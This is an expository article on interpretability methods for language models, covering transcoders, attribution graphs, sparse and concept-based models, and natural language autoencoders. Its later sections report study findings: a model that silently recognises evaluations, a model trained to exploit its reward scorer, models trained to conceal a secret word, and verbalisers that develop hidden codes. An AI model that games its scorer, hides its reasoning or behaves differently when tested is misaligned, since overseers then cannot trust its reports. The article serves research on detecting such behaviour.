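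A larger transcoder makes smaller errors but divides the model's concepts more finely. The Anthropic researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. A specific feature can take over cases from a general one, so that the general one represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Analysts then have to group more features by hand to recover the original concept.

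### Features that matter because they are silent

Graphs show only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 5 from the default connections and −7 from features for a famous name. Its total is −2, so it is inactive and the graph leaves it out. Without the suppression, its value would be 5 and the model might decline to answer. Such suppression can also cause hallucinations. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name, which seems to have suppressed its "can't answer" features, and then attributed a made-up paper to the researcher.

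The Anthropic researchers found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one. This works if the analyst already suspects what is missing. Otherwise, the analyst has almost 30 million inactive features to search at every token.

### From one prompt to all prompts

Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The fixed weights between features apply to every prompt, but most of the strong ones are hard to interpret.

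One reason is interference, a consequence of superposition. Feature directions overlap, so unrelated features get small non-zero weights between them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. But when one direction is compared with 30 million random ones, the largest dot product will be nearly 0.09, and tens of thousands will exceed 0.05. A real connection with a weight of 0.05 could not be distinguished from these by its weight alone. Trained features are not random, so real figures will differ, but adding features makes large accidental connections more likely.

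Transcoders may also break up structures that span many inputs. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of digits. *Circuit Tracing* treats the two accounts as compatible, while Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry. Even if both are compatible, someone who saw only the separate features would not learn that the numbers lie on a curve.

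### What size costs

The Anthropic researchers estimated how much computing it would take to train a cross-layer transcoder for two open Google models. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a transcoder with 2 million features, trained on a billion tokens of text, would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, a transcoder with 5 million features, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take the 3,844 hours mentioned earlier. Training would take 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times as large.

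Storage is a problem too. Lindsey and colleagues calculate that it takes more than 130 terabytes to save the internal values from every layer of a Llama model with only a billion parameters, for a billion tokens. Most research groups have to store a small part at a time and replace it as training proceeds.

The number of possible edges in the graphs grows with the square of the prompt's length. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 feature nodes. Edges can lead only to later layers and to the same or later tokens, which leaves about 5.5 million possible edges. A 2,000-token prompt has about 55 billion. Pruning removes most of these, but pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

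Someone then has to read the graph. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a trained reader can see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture. Those times apply when the method works, and checking the result with interventions takes longer. Each graph explains only one output token, so at an hour per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take one person about half a year of full-time work. Analysts therefore have to guess which few tokens are worth the effort.

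### Long reasoning and agents

Many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next, so a graph of the final answer may lead back only to the model's written reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues describe this problem in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* for a simpler method that scores how much each input token influenced the output. If a model writes "the total is 42" and then answers "42", the method can credit the written total instead of the numbers in the question. They also note that the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens.

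Agents split a task across separate runs of the model. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, the Qwen-3 models extracted facts in one run, updated a store of facts in another and answered questions in a third. If the model extracts a fact wrongly, the error may not surface until much later, and no edge connects the graph of the answer to the graph of the extraction.

The researchers therefore made 200 graphs for each operation and model, and kept the features that recurred. Using these features to guess which operation had caused a wrong answer, they were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model given the record of what the agent had done. The gain is small for so much extra work, although the method needed no labelled failures.

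The same experiments suggest that computation is spread across more features in larger models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the 20 most important features for extracting facts had as much effect as removing 100. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect was still growing when 100 features were removed. If this pattern continues, graphs of larger models will need more nodes to explain the same behaviour. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and the researchers held attention fixed throughout.

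### The largest models with replacements

The largest open model in Circuit Tracer's list of ready-made transcoders has 27 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model when it came out in October 2024, may be larger, but Anthropic has not published its size. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, although it uses around 32 billion of them for each token.

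Anthropic has also drawn an attribution graph for Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model from 2026. The graph used features from sparse autoencoders, so it is not evidence that anyone has built a full replacement for a model of that size. Published replacement models are clearly well behind the frontier, though an exact comparison is impossible because the leading developers don't publish parameter counts.

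### Making the model easier to trace

One way to address the gap in attention is to extend the graph. The graphs that Neuronpedia added in 2026 trace how attention patterns arise, so they could in principle show why the model attends to "Sally". The drawback is that they have many more possible connections, since each attention score depends on pairs of features. *Circuit Tracing* also suggests training readable replacements for the attention layers.

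Another response is to change the model. If training pushes each attention head to draw on very few tokens, there are fewer links to explain. Training a weight-sparse transformer goes further by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero. A neuron that could take input from 4,000 values may then take input from only four, which makes it practical to trace its connections by hand. Barez and colleagues class both as ways to make a model interpretable by design.

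Sparse weights make a model less capable for its size. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained sparse transformers and isolated small, readable circuits for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in computer code. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Models of that size are hundreds of times smaller than the largest models with ready-made transcoders. This approach also requires training a new model, and what people learn from a small sparse transformer may not be true of the large dense one they use.

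### Language models built around concepts

Rudin's advice to build readable models instead of explaining black boxes long seemed impractical for language. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to follow it with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to label text with these concepts and ran it on more than a trillion tokens.

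Steerling-8B has an extra module between the main transformer and the part that chooses tokens. In outline, the module writes the transformer's final vector h as a sum of concept directions v, each multiplied by a strength c, plus a remainder r:

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + r

The score for a token y is the dot product of h with that token's weights W_y, so it splits exactly into

c₁(v₁ · W_y) + c₂(v₂ · W_y) + … + r · W_y

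A reader can see how much each concept added to the score, and a developer can strengthen or weaken a concept. No separate proxy is needed, because the model itself uses the sum of these contributions to choose its output.

The module accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In tests over a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow with scale. The concepts also matched human-readable labels better in larger models, the opposite of the usual trend for proxies.

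These results are encouraging, but they concern only the last step of the computation. The formula shows that a concept contributed to a word, but the main transformer, which determines how strongly the concept is activated, is still a black box. The remainder r is also unlabeled, and the method doesn't help explain models already trained without it.

### Automated labelling and graph reading

Language models can take over some of the work of labelling features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to label a sparse autoencoder's feature from its decoder vector alone, without any text that activates the feature. It does this by inserting the vector into the model's internal values. The trained model can label new features immediately, and an adapter lets it handle features from other language models. But the decoder vector represents a feature's output, and it may be a poor guide to when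 the feature is active.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features automatically, by testing them on prompts that vary one concept at a time and grouping those that respond alike. On two graphs about capital cities, the resulting diagrams had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Capitals are the field's standard easy case, so these scores are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a long agent transcript. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still relied on human experts to extract the final circuit from each graph.

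Automated labeling saves time, but the labels still need to be checked. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can predict when a feature is active but describe only something that tends to occur alongside what the feature does.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does without numbered features and describes a model's internal state in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models. An NLA consists of two networks, both adapted from copies of the target model:

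1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the vector h, taken from one token at one layer of the target, replaces the vector of a placeholder token. It writes four or five short snippets of text.
2. The reconstructor reads only this text. It is a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from, with a final learned step that turns its last vector into an estimate ĥ of the original.
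3. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average vector and E is an average over many tokens. This is Burger's skill score with h̄ as the reference.

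This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style of those summaries. By the end of training, the NLAs, each covering a single layer, reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

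The main stage of training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. That is far less than the estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of the size, but an NLA covers only one layer and shows no connections between states. Using it also takes a lot of compute, because each vector needs a description of about 500 tokens. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical.

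### What the descriptions have revealed

The most convincing success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language, which is evidence that does not depend on the NLA being right.

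In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

Researchers can also edit a description and test the effect. When the model was given the start of a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's internal state. This successfully steered the rhyme about half the time.

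NLAs may also show when a model treats a task as a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the NLA's descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

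Finally, AI agents with access to an NLA audited a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Some found the root cause without seeing any training data, which agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer, as the output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual quirks but not their common cause.

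The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, an NLA's description may include a king or a book that isn't in the text. Claims about general themes are more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more often true than those that don't. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

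### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify a state. Suppose an NLA writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to reconstruct the state. Deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one that has as little effect on the reconstructed vector, would then hardly change the score. An intervention could distinguish a true claim from a false one, because they predict different changes in the model's behaviour.

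Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims from descriptions hurts reconstruction more than removing false ones, but they tested only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is not evidence about claims describing what the model is doing, which are the ones an auditor wants. They also give a weaker reading of the evaluation results, on which a state that merely registers an artificial-looking prompt would respond to the same changes as a belief about being tested.

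The objection does not undermine the Russian case, where the researchers confirmed the explanation independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend such checks and treat NLAs as a source of hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works least well where people most need it, because nobody has an independent record of a production model's hidden aims. They are also right to worry about how the public will understand the results. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", a stronger claim than a reconstruction score can support.

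*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds experimental evidence from an artificial setting where the true content of every state was known. Verbalisers and reconstructors trained together in this setting consistently developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction relied on. Two obvious changes to the training did not prevent this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them or translating them into French. Reconstruction barely got worse. This is good evidence against codes hidden in the exact wording, but weaker evidence against codes made of false statements, because a false statement such as "the text mentions a king" could stand for something else just as well in French.

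Models with planted secrets allow a more direct check. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's internal state from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. NLAs can therefore uncover something a model conceals, but naming a hidden word only requires identifying a state, which reconstruction rewards. It doesn't test whether an NLA can correctly explain what the state does.
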